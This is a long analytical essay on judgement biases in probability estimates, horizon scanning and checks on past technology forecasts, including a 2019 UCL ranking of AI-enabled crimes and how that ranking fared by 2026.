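In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a panel judges whether criminals will use AI to steal more than $1 million from some company this year. "Yes" has a support of 2 and "no" has a support of 3, so the panel answers 2/5, or 40%. Another panel gets the same question with the words "through a cloned face, a cloned voice, a forged email or any other means" added. The list raises the support for "yes" to 3.5, and the answer becomes 3.5/6.5, or 54%. Listing reasons why the theft might fail lowers the answer. If support for "no" rises to 5 while "yes" stays at 2, the answer is 2/7, or 29%. The question has the same meaning in all three cases.

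*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) showed that doctors respond in this way to short descriptions of patients. In one experiment, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and they put 50% on the last of these. The other half also saw three further diagnoses, including appendicitis. They put a total of 69% on those three and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The first group put 31% on gastroenteritis and the second put 16%.

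In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues had 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each physician about only one outcome.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
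| Total | 164% |

Redelmeier and colleagues asked groups of doctors to estimate the probability of different outcomes for the same patient. Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, so the groups' estimates should have added up to 100%, but every group overestimated its outcome compared with the rates in the medical literature. When 149 medical students were given the same patient and only two possibilities, survival or death in hospital, their average estimates were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. The doctors seem to have discounted the outcomes their question didn't name, which is less likely with only two outcomes because naming one brings the other to mind.

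In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the two judged probabilities in a pair summed to more than the whole in some cases and to less in others.

The wording of a list can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether to order a brain scan for a woman with fever and a headache. Of the students who saw sinusitis as the only named diagnosis, 20% ordered the scan, compared with 32% of those who also saw more serious diagnoses named.

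A panel can use the 100% rule to check its estimates if the outcomes exclude one another, as arrival dates do. Threats on a ministry's list usually don't, so 20 of them could each have a 60% chance without contradiction. Suppose separate panels each estimate the chance that live face cloning will first go on sale in one of four periods: within a year, in one to three years, in three to ten years, and later or never. Their estimates should sum to 100%. If they sum to 164%, at least one panel has paid more attention to its own period than to the others.

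### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which the economist Bryan Caplan summarised on Econlib (2006). Consultants were selling these exercises as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that people who imagine many futures will be less sure of any one of them. Tetlock had the experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy.

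Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities summed to about 100%. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities summed to 158%. Tetlock's explanation is that an expert starts with a general idea, such as the break-up of Canada, and then follows particular paths: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, Alberta explores ties with the United States. Each path is vivid and believable, and it becomes harder to keep the other possibilities in mind.

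The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes generally predicted better, and *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds that hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them. In the scenario exercise, however, foxes who specialised in the country concerned inflated their estimates most, while hedgehogs avoided the mistake by dismissing the odd possibilities.

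This is the most relevant experiment for screening because it used real experts, real scenarios and questions whose outcomes later became known, but its evidence on accuracy is thin. Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada, whereas the finding that the exercise made forecasts worse depends on what happened in two countries. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined how the scores of old expert forecasts would change if history had gone differently. They showed that a single event can matter a great deal: the experts' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

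### When several scenarios help

Other experiments support the consultants. Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on decision making, reported in 1993 that people who worked through several scenarios became less overconfident and gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. He argued that planners could use the conjunction fallacy to their advantage, because a detailed, believable story makes people take seriously an outcome they would otherwise rule out.

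I think his results and Tetlock's are compatible.

People who give a range for an unknown number, such as next year's oil price, usually make it too narrow, so an exercise that makes more outcomes seem possible improves the range. The same exercise makes estimates worse when people assign probabilities to a list of competing outcomes. Those probabilities must add up to 100%, and making more of the outcomes seem possible pushes the total too high. A ministry estimating how many frauds to budget for might therefore gain from considering several scenarios, while one judging which of several outcomes will occur might do better without them.

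Wider ranges are not automatically more accurate, however, as with the "surprising" extremes in Derbyshire and colleagues' experiment.

Explaining why an outcome might occur can make people believe in it more, and explaining the opposite outcome can undo some of that effect. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment in which the psychologist Craig Anderson gave people invented data on firefighters and asked them to explain why those who liked risk did better at the job, or why they did worse. After he told them the data were fictional, those who had written one explanation still believed in the relationship they had explained more strongly than people who had written none. Also explaining the opposite relationship reduced the bias but left some preference for the first. Describing both relationships before seeing any data worked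 equally well. Later experiments on sports predictions found that almost any alternative reduced the bias, as long as people found it plausible.

Litchfield and Fan ran two experiments in which participants had to come up with their own explanations for a problem at a burger chain, where a district manager complained that her staff were lazy and stole food. Asking for several explanations made people more willing to put off acting while they looked for information, and made their alternative explanations more detailed. But some participants who had several good explanations felt they needed no more data. A panel that has written four scenarios could make the same mistake and treat the set as complete because each scenario is good.

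### Tests of remedies

The easiest remedy is to change the question. Tversky and Kahneman tried this on the heart attack problem by asking students what share of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what share were over 55 and had had one.

| Version of the question | Students who gave the narrower group a higher figure |
|---|---|
| Percentages for both groups | 65% |
| Also asks what percentage are over 55 | 31% |
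| Asks how many of 100 men, not what percentage | 25% |
| Asks how many of 100 men, and how many are over 55 | 11% |

Asking how many people fit each description helps because it is easy to see that one group is part of the other. It helps less when each person sees only one description. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' replication, each person estimated a number out of 100 for a single description of Linda, and the effect remained. This suggests that screening panels should see the general threat and the detailed story side by side on one form and estimate, for example, in how many of 100 possible futures each would happen. Arguments are less reliable. When Tversky and Kahneman showed students a correct and an incorrect argument about Linda, 65% preferred the incorrect one.

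Redelmeier and colleagues suggest breaking both the possibility under discussion and its alternatives into specific cases, so that people compare them at a similar level of detail. A panel assessing the video-call fraud would list the ways it could fail as carefully as the ways it could work. They did not test whether this made doctors more accurate.

Short training in probability has better evidence behind it. The Good Judgment Project assigned some volunteers to a course of less than an hour on base rates and common biases. Over four years of tournaments, their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. The gain is modest, but it was measured on hundreds of real questions whose outcomes became known, and few of the other experiments used such questions. Most of those experiments took a few minutes and asked about an imaginary person, a hypothetical patient or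 a remote political event. None of the experiments described here asked when a technology would arrive and then checked the answers. A panel therefore has no grounds for correcting its probabilities by dividing them by 1.58 or any other figure from these studies.

Intelligence agencies have relied more on structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for weighing evidence. In one of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, analysts list explanations and mark how well each piece of evidence fits each one. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts trained in the technique with others from the same cohort who used no set method. The trained analysts judged the usefulness of information better, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Both groups gave a category a higher total probability when the researchers split it into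 parts.

Arithmetic improved the same analysts' estimates more than the technique had. Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to sum to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. But making probabilities sum to 100% does not correct every error. The doctors who read about the woman with abdominal pain already had to do this, and a longer list of diagnoses still halved the probability they gave to gastroenteritis.

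Averaging raises the question of whether people should discuss their estimates first. When President Obama's advisers discussed whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad, they gave probabilities from about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%, according to a class by Tetlock that Edge (2015) published. Officials who answer in turn hear the earlier figures, and a junior official may hesitate to contradict them. The Delphi method avoids this by collecting answers anonymously over several rounds. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured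 group methods, so the benefit may come from having rules for the exchange rather than from anonymous rounds in particular.

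## Horizon scans and ranked lists of threats

Horizon scans also depend on private judgements and rules for discussing them, but participants first have to find the possibilities to judge.

### From a long list to a short one

A panel led by the Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland has scanned for new threats and opportunities for wildlife every year since 2009. Groups in other fields have copied its procedure, including the one that ran the 2017 scan of biological engineering. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the 17th round in enough detail to follow each step.

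The organisers first set the scope, which covers the question, the region, the time span, who will take part and who will use the result. If the scope is too wide, the items on the list can't be compared. The US Forest Service found in a trial run that "natural resources and the environment" was too broad and narrowed its scan to forests (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024, in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*). The conservation panel asks for issues that are largely unknown and might affect wildlife worldwide within five to ten years.

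Participants then gather signals, which are early evidence such as a research paper, a patent or a news report. For the 2026 scan, 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted about 700 people and put forward 96 issues. The organisers removed six that fell outside the scope and merged duplicates, which left 88. Scans that start from thousands of signals also need clustering, in which people or software group signals about the same issue.

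Each participant privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and possible impact. The organisers turned the scores into ranks so that generous scorers had no more influence than strict ones. People tire when they score a long list, so the organisers handed out three versions in different orders. They also dropped issues that more than 55% of the participants had already heard of, although participants could argue for keeping one.

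This left 35 issues for a workshop in September 2025. Beforehand, each participant looked into four or five issues that someone else had submitted. At the workshop, the group debated every issue and scored it again in private, and the 15 issues with the highest median ranks became the published list. Wintle and colleagues say that a shortlist usually contains 10% to 30% of the original items, and that a busy policymaker may have time for only 15 to 20 half-page summaries.

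### Finding new issues and following known ones

The conservation panel uses what Wintle and colleagues call exploratory scanning, a search for the first signs of something new. Issue-centred scanning starts with a known issue and looks for further signals that it is growing or fading. For voice cloning, an exploratory scan might have picked up the first research demonstration. An issue-centred scan would then have followed the software's price, the length of recording it needed and the number of police reports.

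Australia's government has used an issue-centred system, the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, since 2006. Software collects news, research and social media posts that mention particular diseases or words such as "outbreak", and registered users promote the items that matter. The system once helped find a route by which a known virus, oyster herpes, could spread. It picked up a report of the virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that French businesses ruined by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

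Anyone screening AI scenarios for the next three years will probably get more from issue-centred scanning, because a technology that will matter that soon has usually left some trace already. *Scanning the horizon*, a review of scanning methods in health and biomedicine by Hines, Yu and colleagues, excluded scans that looked less than two years ahead because it considered such innovations to be in late development already. *Trouble on the horizon*, on invasive species, criticises researchers for applying the term "horizon scanning" to near-term monitoring. A ministry that commissions a "horizon scan" of AI to learn what criminals will do next year may therefore get a list of distant developments instead.

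### Scanning with software

The OECD review covers 129 exercises, from those of single government units to international programmes. It lists advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering among the important technologies. It reports that scanners have difficulty interpreting early signals, and it calls for firmer standards. Part of its material came from *Scan of scans*, a project by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI that collected 64 openly available technology scans from 2020 to 2025.

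Newer methods in the OECD review use AI to analyse text. *Weak signals in science and technologies 2024*, an example of text mining, lists 221 early-stage technologies in twelve clusters, found by running software over scientific papers and patents. Such software can look for signs that a field is taking shape, such as researchers describing an idea in excited language and later shortening its name to an acronym because they expect readers to know it.

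Software can read far more than a panel can, but it misses whatever is unpublished, secret or behind a paywall, which usually includes criminals' methods. A keyword search also finds only what someone thought to look for. A list of 221 signals is far longer than a minister will read, so people still have to choose among them, with the same difficulties as before.

Foresight practitioners now routinely use generative AI for some of this work. World Economic Forum and OECD (2025) surveyed 167 practitioners in 55 countries. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), between 60% and 69% used AI for tasks such as summarising research, scanning and clustering signals, and almost all thought it supplemented human insight rather than replacing it. The survey did not test whether AI helps practitioners choose the issues that later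 matter, which would require old scans with known outcomes.

### Ranking crimes that use AI

In February 2019 researchers at University College London held a two-day workshop on how criminals and terrorists might use AI over the following 15 years. The 31 delegates were 14 academics, 10 people from public bodies (such as the police, the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory) and 7 people from companies. Apart from three Polish company delegates, most worked in Britain.

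The organisers had collected examples beforehand from research papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture, treating fiction as a sign of what people were worried about. One entry, "market bombing", resembles a Cold War plot in fiction in which Russia tries to cause a financial crash by suddenly selling its dollars. Delegates could add crimes of their own. In small mixed groups, they rated each crime on four criteria:

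- harm to victims and society
- profit, which could mean money, terror or damage to someone's reputation
- achievability, given the technology, data and engineering the crime would need
- difficulty of defeat, meaning how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

The groups wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid of 16 squares for each criterion. The grid had seven columns holding one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes, so that most crimes had to go in the middle and only a few at either end. The columns counted from −3 to +3. After the workshop, the organisers averaged the groups' scores for similar crimes, put the four criteria on a common scale and combined them:

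severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit).

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for how much damage it does. Taking the smaller sum means a crime needs a high score on both to rate as severe. Suppose a nuisance crime scores 1.5 for achievability, 1 for difficulty of defeat, −1 for harm and 0.5 for profit. Its sums are 2.5 and −0.5, so its severity is −0.5, and making it easier to commit would not raise that.

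The organisers told delegates to rate harm as if the crime had succeeded, which avoids the double counting that affected the sceptic in the four-step fraud. *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), which announced the results, gives the number of crimes as 20.

| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
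| Medium | Military robots; fraudulent "AI" products; data poisoning; learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; locking people out of online services; tricking face recognition; market bombing |
| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; AI-written fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forged art and music |

Impersonation came first overall and scored highly on all four criteria. Forgery came last.

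### How the ranking had fared by 2026

The best-known case of the top-ranked crime came within five years. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a fraud. The employee's doubts went away after a video call with what looked and sounded like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

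The delegates had ranked the right crime first, but some of the details differed from what they expected. They thought individuals would probably be easier targets than institutions, and one of their examples was a faked child asking elderly parents for money on a video call. The organisers also expected interactive fakes to come after the existing scripted ones, but Hong Kong police said that the thieves had prepared the footage from existing recordings and that the fake colleagues gave orders without really conversing.

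Arup's loss would not have counted under the rule suggested earlier for settling a forecast of such a fraud, because it came two years after the deadline and the rule excluded recorded clips. A forecaster who gave that exact scenario a low probability would have been right, but a company relying on the forecast could still have lost $25 million.

Other crimes in the top group have also occurred. Criminals use chatbots to write phishing messages tailored to each recipient, and people run websites full of AI-written news, though researchers disagree about how much such material affects elections. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to write the extortion demands. The delegates had imagined similar blackmail, but they expected the victims to be private individuals.

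The ranking's clearest miss is attacks using driverless cars. Delegates rated them highly achievable, even though fully driverless cars were not on sale and an attacker would have had to override their safety systems. The vehicle attacks that made headlines afterwards, such as those in Magdeburg in 2024 and New Orleans in 2025, had human drivers. None of the four criteria covered whether a criminal had an easier way to do the same thing, such as driving the vehicle themselves.

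It is harder to say whether criminals have disrupted AI-controlled systems, since the category is loose. People regularly trick chatbots and coding assistants into misbehaving, but the delegates had in mind power cuts, gridlock and interrupted food supplies.

Several crimes at the bottom of the list flourished. AI-written reviews became common enough for the US Federal Trade Commission to cover them in a 2024 ban on fake reviews. The organisers noted that people were already exploiting biased algorithms on a wide scale in 2019. Forgery scored lowest partly because AI could not make a physical painting that would fool an auction house, but music needs no physical object. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged a musician with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play AI-generated songs under invented artists' names. Sending robots through letterboxes,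 however, has not become a recognised method of burglary.

By a rough count, four of the six top-ranked crimes have clearly happened, and so have at least three of the six bottom-ranked ones. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to which crimes would occur. It was a better guide to harm, since one impersonation cost Arup more than twice what the musician allegedly collected, and most fake reviews do little damage individually.

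The largest error concerns scale. Delegates rated stalking and other abuse of individuals low because they saw no way for one offender to do it to large numbers of people, and none of the 20 entries was specifically about fake sexual images of real people. Websites that turn an ordinary photograph into a nude have since made this kind of abuse a mass problem, because thousands of offenders can use the same tool even if each targets only one person. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of these sites in August 2024, he said they had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

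Learning-based cyberattacks were in the middle group partly because delegates were unsure that anyone could carry them out. By late 2026 security agencies were reporting a sharp rise in attacks run with AI agents. The organisers' window runs to 2034, so the rest of the list may still prove more or less accurate than it looks now.

### Looking back at older scans

Few people who run horizon scans have checked their results. Hines and colleagues read 101 publications from 2008 to 2018 but could not evaluate the scanning methods in detail, partly because the publications reported so inconsistently how well the methods worked. They concluded that it was too early to recommend any single method.

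Sutherland's panel is an exception because, after its tenth scan, it went back to the 15 topics on its first list, from 2009. It reviewed the research on each topic, counted how often scientific papers and news reports had mentioned it before and after 2009, and scored how much its importance had changed. Wintle and colleagues report that five topics, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data, had grown markedly in prominence and effect. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged and one had had little effect.

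The hit rate is therefore 33% if only the five count, or 73% if the moderate cases count too. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), a post by panel members on The Applied Ecologist's Blog, says of the same check that "almost all" the issues had increased in importance. That may describe the scores fairly, but a topic can gain importance and remain minor. The panel was also judging its own work, and a rising number of mentions is only weak evidence because more scientific papers are published every year.

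The check provides better evidence that the panel spotted issues early. When researchers questioned 12 conservation organisations in 2010, about three-quarters of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue, and more than half had not heard of synthetic meat. It is not known whether the 15 topics the panel chose did better than the ones it rejected.

Health services have better data, because a drug or device either reaches patients or does not. One early warning system for medical technologies caught 71% of those that went on to have an impact and correctly passed over 73% of those that did not. Only 14% of the technologies it flagged turned out to matter, which is less of a contradiction than it seems. The figures imply that about 6 in every 100 technologies had an impact, which gives roughly this pattern:

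| Out of 100 technologies | Flagged | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| 6 that had an impact | 4 | 2 |
| 94 that did not | 25 | 69 |

Flagged technologies were more than twice as likely to matter as technologies in general, and those the system passed over were rarely important. A scan like this is good for discarding items but poor at identifying the ones that will matter. The 71% is based on very few cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 92%.

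Douw and Vondeling found a similar imbalance when they tested oncologists' judgements of new cancer drugs over five years. The doctors were good at recognising drugs that would have little impact but missed 37% of those that needed official guidance. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a more favourable result from a long-term Delphi study in health, which was accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spain's national health scan identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the scan's main sources, 31% later received a full official assessment, in every case three years after the scan had found them. That figure probably understates the scan's success with recent technologies, which have had little time to be assessed, and may overstate it for others, because flagging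 a technology can prompt officials to assess it.

In the ten-year look back at the issues the conservation panel chose for 2016, the rise of artificial superintelligence stands out for developing rapidly. AI was then a peripheral concern for conservationists and is now part of their routine monitoring, according to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025). The 2016 list also included unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which governments partly prevented by international agreement. A warning that helps prevent harm can lower a scan's apparent hit rate, because a scorer who counts only harms that occurred would mark it as a miss. Marking the Arctic warning as a success would require evidence that the fishing was coming and that the scan contributed to the agreement. Wintle and colleagues say that a scan's influence is difficult to trace even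 where a policy matches it.

### What the procedure favours and leaves out

The choice of participants shapes the list. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* acknowledges that its issues reflect its participants, most of whom came from richer countries, with too few from industry, local communities and policymaking. The UCL workshop had police officers, bankers and computer scientists, who know fraud and hacking well. That may be partly why it gave abuse between individuals a low rating, though a different group might have made the same mistake.

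Many scans are designed to favour novelty over importance. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, participants gave 1 point to any well-known issue, however serious, and up to 1,000 to a little-known issue with large likely effects. Wintle and colleagues found that participants drift towards familiar problems without such a rule. The rule suits a panel whose readers already know about habitat loss, but it would be a poor way to screen AI threats. It would remove video-call fraud from the list as soon as the Arup case became widely known, when criminals were most likely to copy it.

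A scan's scope can also exclude important issues. The 2026 conservation panel removed six issues before scoring, all about changes in government funding, in a year of record cuts to science and conservation budgets.

Broad issues tend to score higher than specific ones. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* gives the example of "regulation of bioengineering", which covers many narrower issues and so typically scores higher than any of them. By the conjunction rule, this order is correct if the scores measure likelihood, but it is unhelpful if a ministry is using the shortlist to decide where to spend money. The UCL list mixed broad and specific threats, ranking "disrupting AI-controlled systems" alongside robots that climb through letterboxes, and the organisers admitted that such differences made comparison difficult.

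Participants also give extra weight to what is in the news. During the UCL workshop, a newspaper reported that the makers of an AI text generator considered it too dangerous to release, and the organisers cited the story to support the high achievability score for AI-written fake news. The organisers accepted that anxieties about election interference and disinformation had shaped the discussions. The story was real evidence about the technology, and the delegates were right that the technology would work. But they might have given a different score if they had met a month earlier, even though the technology would have been the same.

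Most scans leave no usable record of what they rejected. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field has no standard guidance on reporting how scanners identify, select and prioritise items. Wintle and colleagues add that nobody has properly studied the issues that scans missed. Organisers could easily record what they reject, as a scan of Antarctic research priorities shows. Its organisers cut about 1,000 submitted questions to 80 and put all 1,000 in a public database, so anyone can later compare the selected questions with the rejected ones.

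### Rankings that events cannot contradict

The UCL list is hard to prove wrong. It gave no probabilities and only a 15-year window, so a crime that has not happened by 2026 may still happen. The grids also forced the delegates to put one crime at the top of every column of scores, even if none was feasible. A high score for achievability therefore meant that a crime was more achievable than the others being scored, not that anyone could commit it by a given year.

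Readers can still mistake a rank for a forecast. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* ranked its issues to choose ten, but listed them by theme because a ranked list could suggest that lower-ranked issues were less urgent.

Adding a date, a threshold and a probability would make such a list testable. Suppose that in 2019 the delegates had estimated, for each of the 20 crimes, the chance that police or prosecutors somewhere would report a case involving more than $1 million by the end of 2024. If they had given impersonation 80% and forgery 10%, and if the music royalties count as forgery, their Brier scores would have been 0.04 and 0.81. The second score would have shown that they had underrated forgery because they were thinking only of paintings. Wintle and colleagues recommend something close to this, saying that scanners should ideally judge how likely each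 issue is to pass some threshold within a set time, and decide which issues matter most in a separate exercise with the officials who have to act on them.

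## Technology foresight surveys checked years later

Foresight surveys publish a forecast year for every topic, which horizon scanners rarely do, and the earliest of those years passed decades ago. Researchers who checked old technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

### How a survey arrives at a date

A foresight survey starts with a list of topics. According to MEXT, Japan's science ministry, a steering panel of 11 people and seven field panels with 74 members wrote the 702 topics for the country's 2019 survey. They drew on the 923 topics of the previous round, the minutes of government councils, press releases, research grants and a map of 895 active research areas. They also used 233 signals from a horizon scan.

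Each topic is a sentence about a technology, and its last words usually specify whether the technology must be scientifically understood, developed, put to practical use, or widely used. The stage makes a large difference to the expected date. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, the experts expected a drug that stops cancer from spreading to be developed by 2023 and to reach general clinical use by 2032.

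Experts then answer the same questionnaire twice. The most recent survey had 836 topics running to 2055, according to *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), the invitation to respondents from NISTEP, the institute in charge. NISTEP asked how important each topic was, how Japan compared with other countries, when the topic would be realised, and what Japan should tackle first to realise it. Only people who answered in the first round could answer in the second.

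The published date is the median, or middle, answer. The years a quarter and three quarters of the way through the ordered answers show the spread. If nine experts in 2018 had given 2020, 2021, 2022, 2024, 2025, 2027, 2030, 2035 and 2040 as the year live face cloning would first work, the published date would be 2025. A ministry that cared only about the next three years would probably drop the topic, although two of the nine experts expected the technology by 2021.

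The second round makes experts with unusual forecasts harder to identify. Yokoo and Koshiba found that the range of answers narrowed to around five years in about half of the topics. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, blames this narrowing for a famous miss. In the sixth survey, in 1997, the experts forecast that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. They had filled in the questionnaire just before scientists announced that Dolly the sheep had been born the previous July. Yokoo thinks the median may have hidden a few prescient answers. It is also possible that nobody on the panel foresaw it.

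### Japan's own check

In 2009 NISTEP asked twelve expert panels to review the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys, from 1971 to 1992. The panels judged about 70% of the topics to be fully or partially realised and the rest not realised. They did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had been realised. The 70% figure therefore does not measure whether topics were realised on time.

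The realisation rate also depends heavily on the middle category of verdict. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of realisation rates by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, compiles the verdicts given about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
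| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1971 survey did best if only full realisation counts, and worst if partial realisation counts too. The steady fall in the first column does not mean the experts got worse, because the mix of topics also changed. Topics about scientific understanding or widespread use, which are harder to complete or to judge, grew from 20% of the list in 1971 to 33% in 1992, while topics the experts expected relatively soon fell from 24% to 2%. The surveys looked 30 years ahead, so some of the "not realised" topics were not yet due.

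The institute repeated the exercise for NISTEP in *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), which covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Staff looked for press releases and news reports showing that a topic had been realised, sent the doubtful ones to NISTEP's network of experts, and had specialists make the final judgement. Again, about 70% were fully or partially realised. Many of the specialists had worked on foresight surveys, which may have made them more lenient.

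For some topics, the forecast date moved back about as fast as time passed. In 1977 the experts expected an effective way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. In 1982 they said 1999, in 1987 they said 2002 and in 1992 they said 2007, always 15 to 17 years ahead. The last three surveys also listed this topic under a second field, with dates a few years later. The date for a traffic control system for large cities also moved back, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. Transport and energy had low realisation rates overall.

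Other topics were realised earlier than the experts had forecast. The panels judged that 20% to 30% of the topics in the first five surveys that the experts had dated later than the 20-year check had already been at least partially realised. The share was much higher in life science, where the panels counted 29 of the fifth survey's 46 topics dated after 2010 as fully or partially realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two had come early.

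The experts of 1992 expected AI "that mimicks the thought process in the brain" in 2017, but the panel of 2009 marked it as partially realised, making it one of the early arrivals. That was three years before neural networks broke through in image recognition, so the verdict reflects how broadly "partially" can be interpreted more than the state of AI in 2009.

Britain ran its own large Delphi survey in 1994, as part of its first Technology Foresight Programme. Brandes (2009) reviewed the experts' estimates and found them too optimistic. Only the estimates that had fallen due by then can be used to judge the panel's accuracy, but they are also the closest to the three-year window that matters for screening.

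### A famous list and a set of military forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and one of the founders of scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they called very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 of the 100 passed. The pass rate was about 80% in computing and communications and 50% or lower in the other eight fields. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

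Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that there is nothing to compare the 45% hit rate with, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to assess. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, and described a separate list of less likely innovations as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they presumably put the main list above that. If they gave every item 90%, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

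Kahn and Wiener also said that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser seems right that this applies to their broad scenarios, and not to a list of innovations with "very likely" in its title.

The best result comes from the US Army. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army study and a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields. They counted a forecast as true if, in any country, the system had been built and had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

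Forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87. Those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, and those about weapons aimed at a visible target scored 0.50.

Several choices affected the total. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge. They included near opposites, such as a forecast that aircraft would carry laser weapons and another that they would not, so one of the two was bound to earn some credit. They also deleted caveats, so a forecast that a technology might be available if research went well became a statement that it would be, which earned full marks if the technology arrived and none if it didn't. They did not count developments that the five works failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation, since a country can suffer as much from a weapon nobody forecast as from a wrong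 forecast.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye et al. (2013) scored forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year. For example, a 2010 forecast for 2020 succeeded if the event happened between 2017 and 2023. By that test, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

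| Study | What it scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoo | Topics from five Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | At least partially realised by 2009, whatever the expected year | About 70% |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military statements about 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use, with part marks | 76% |
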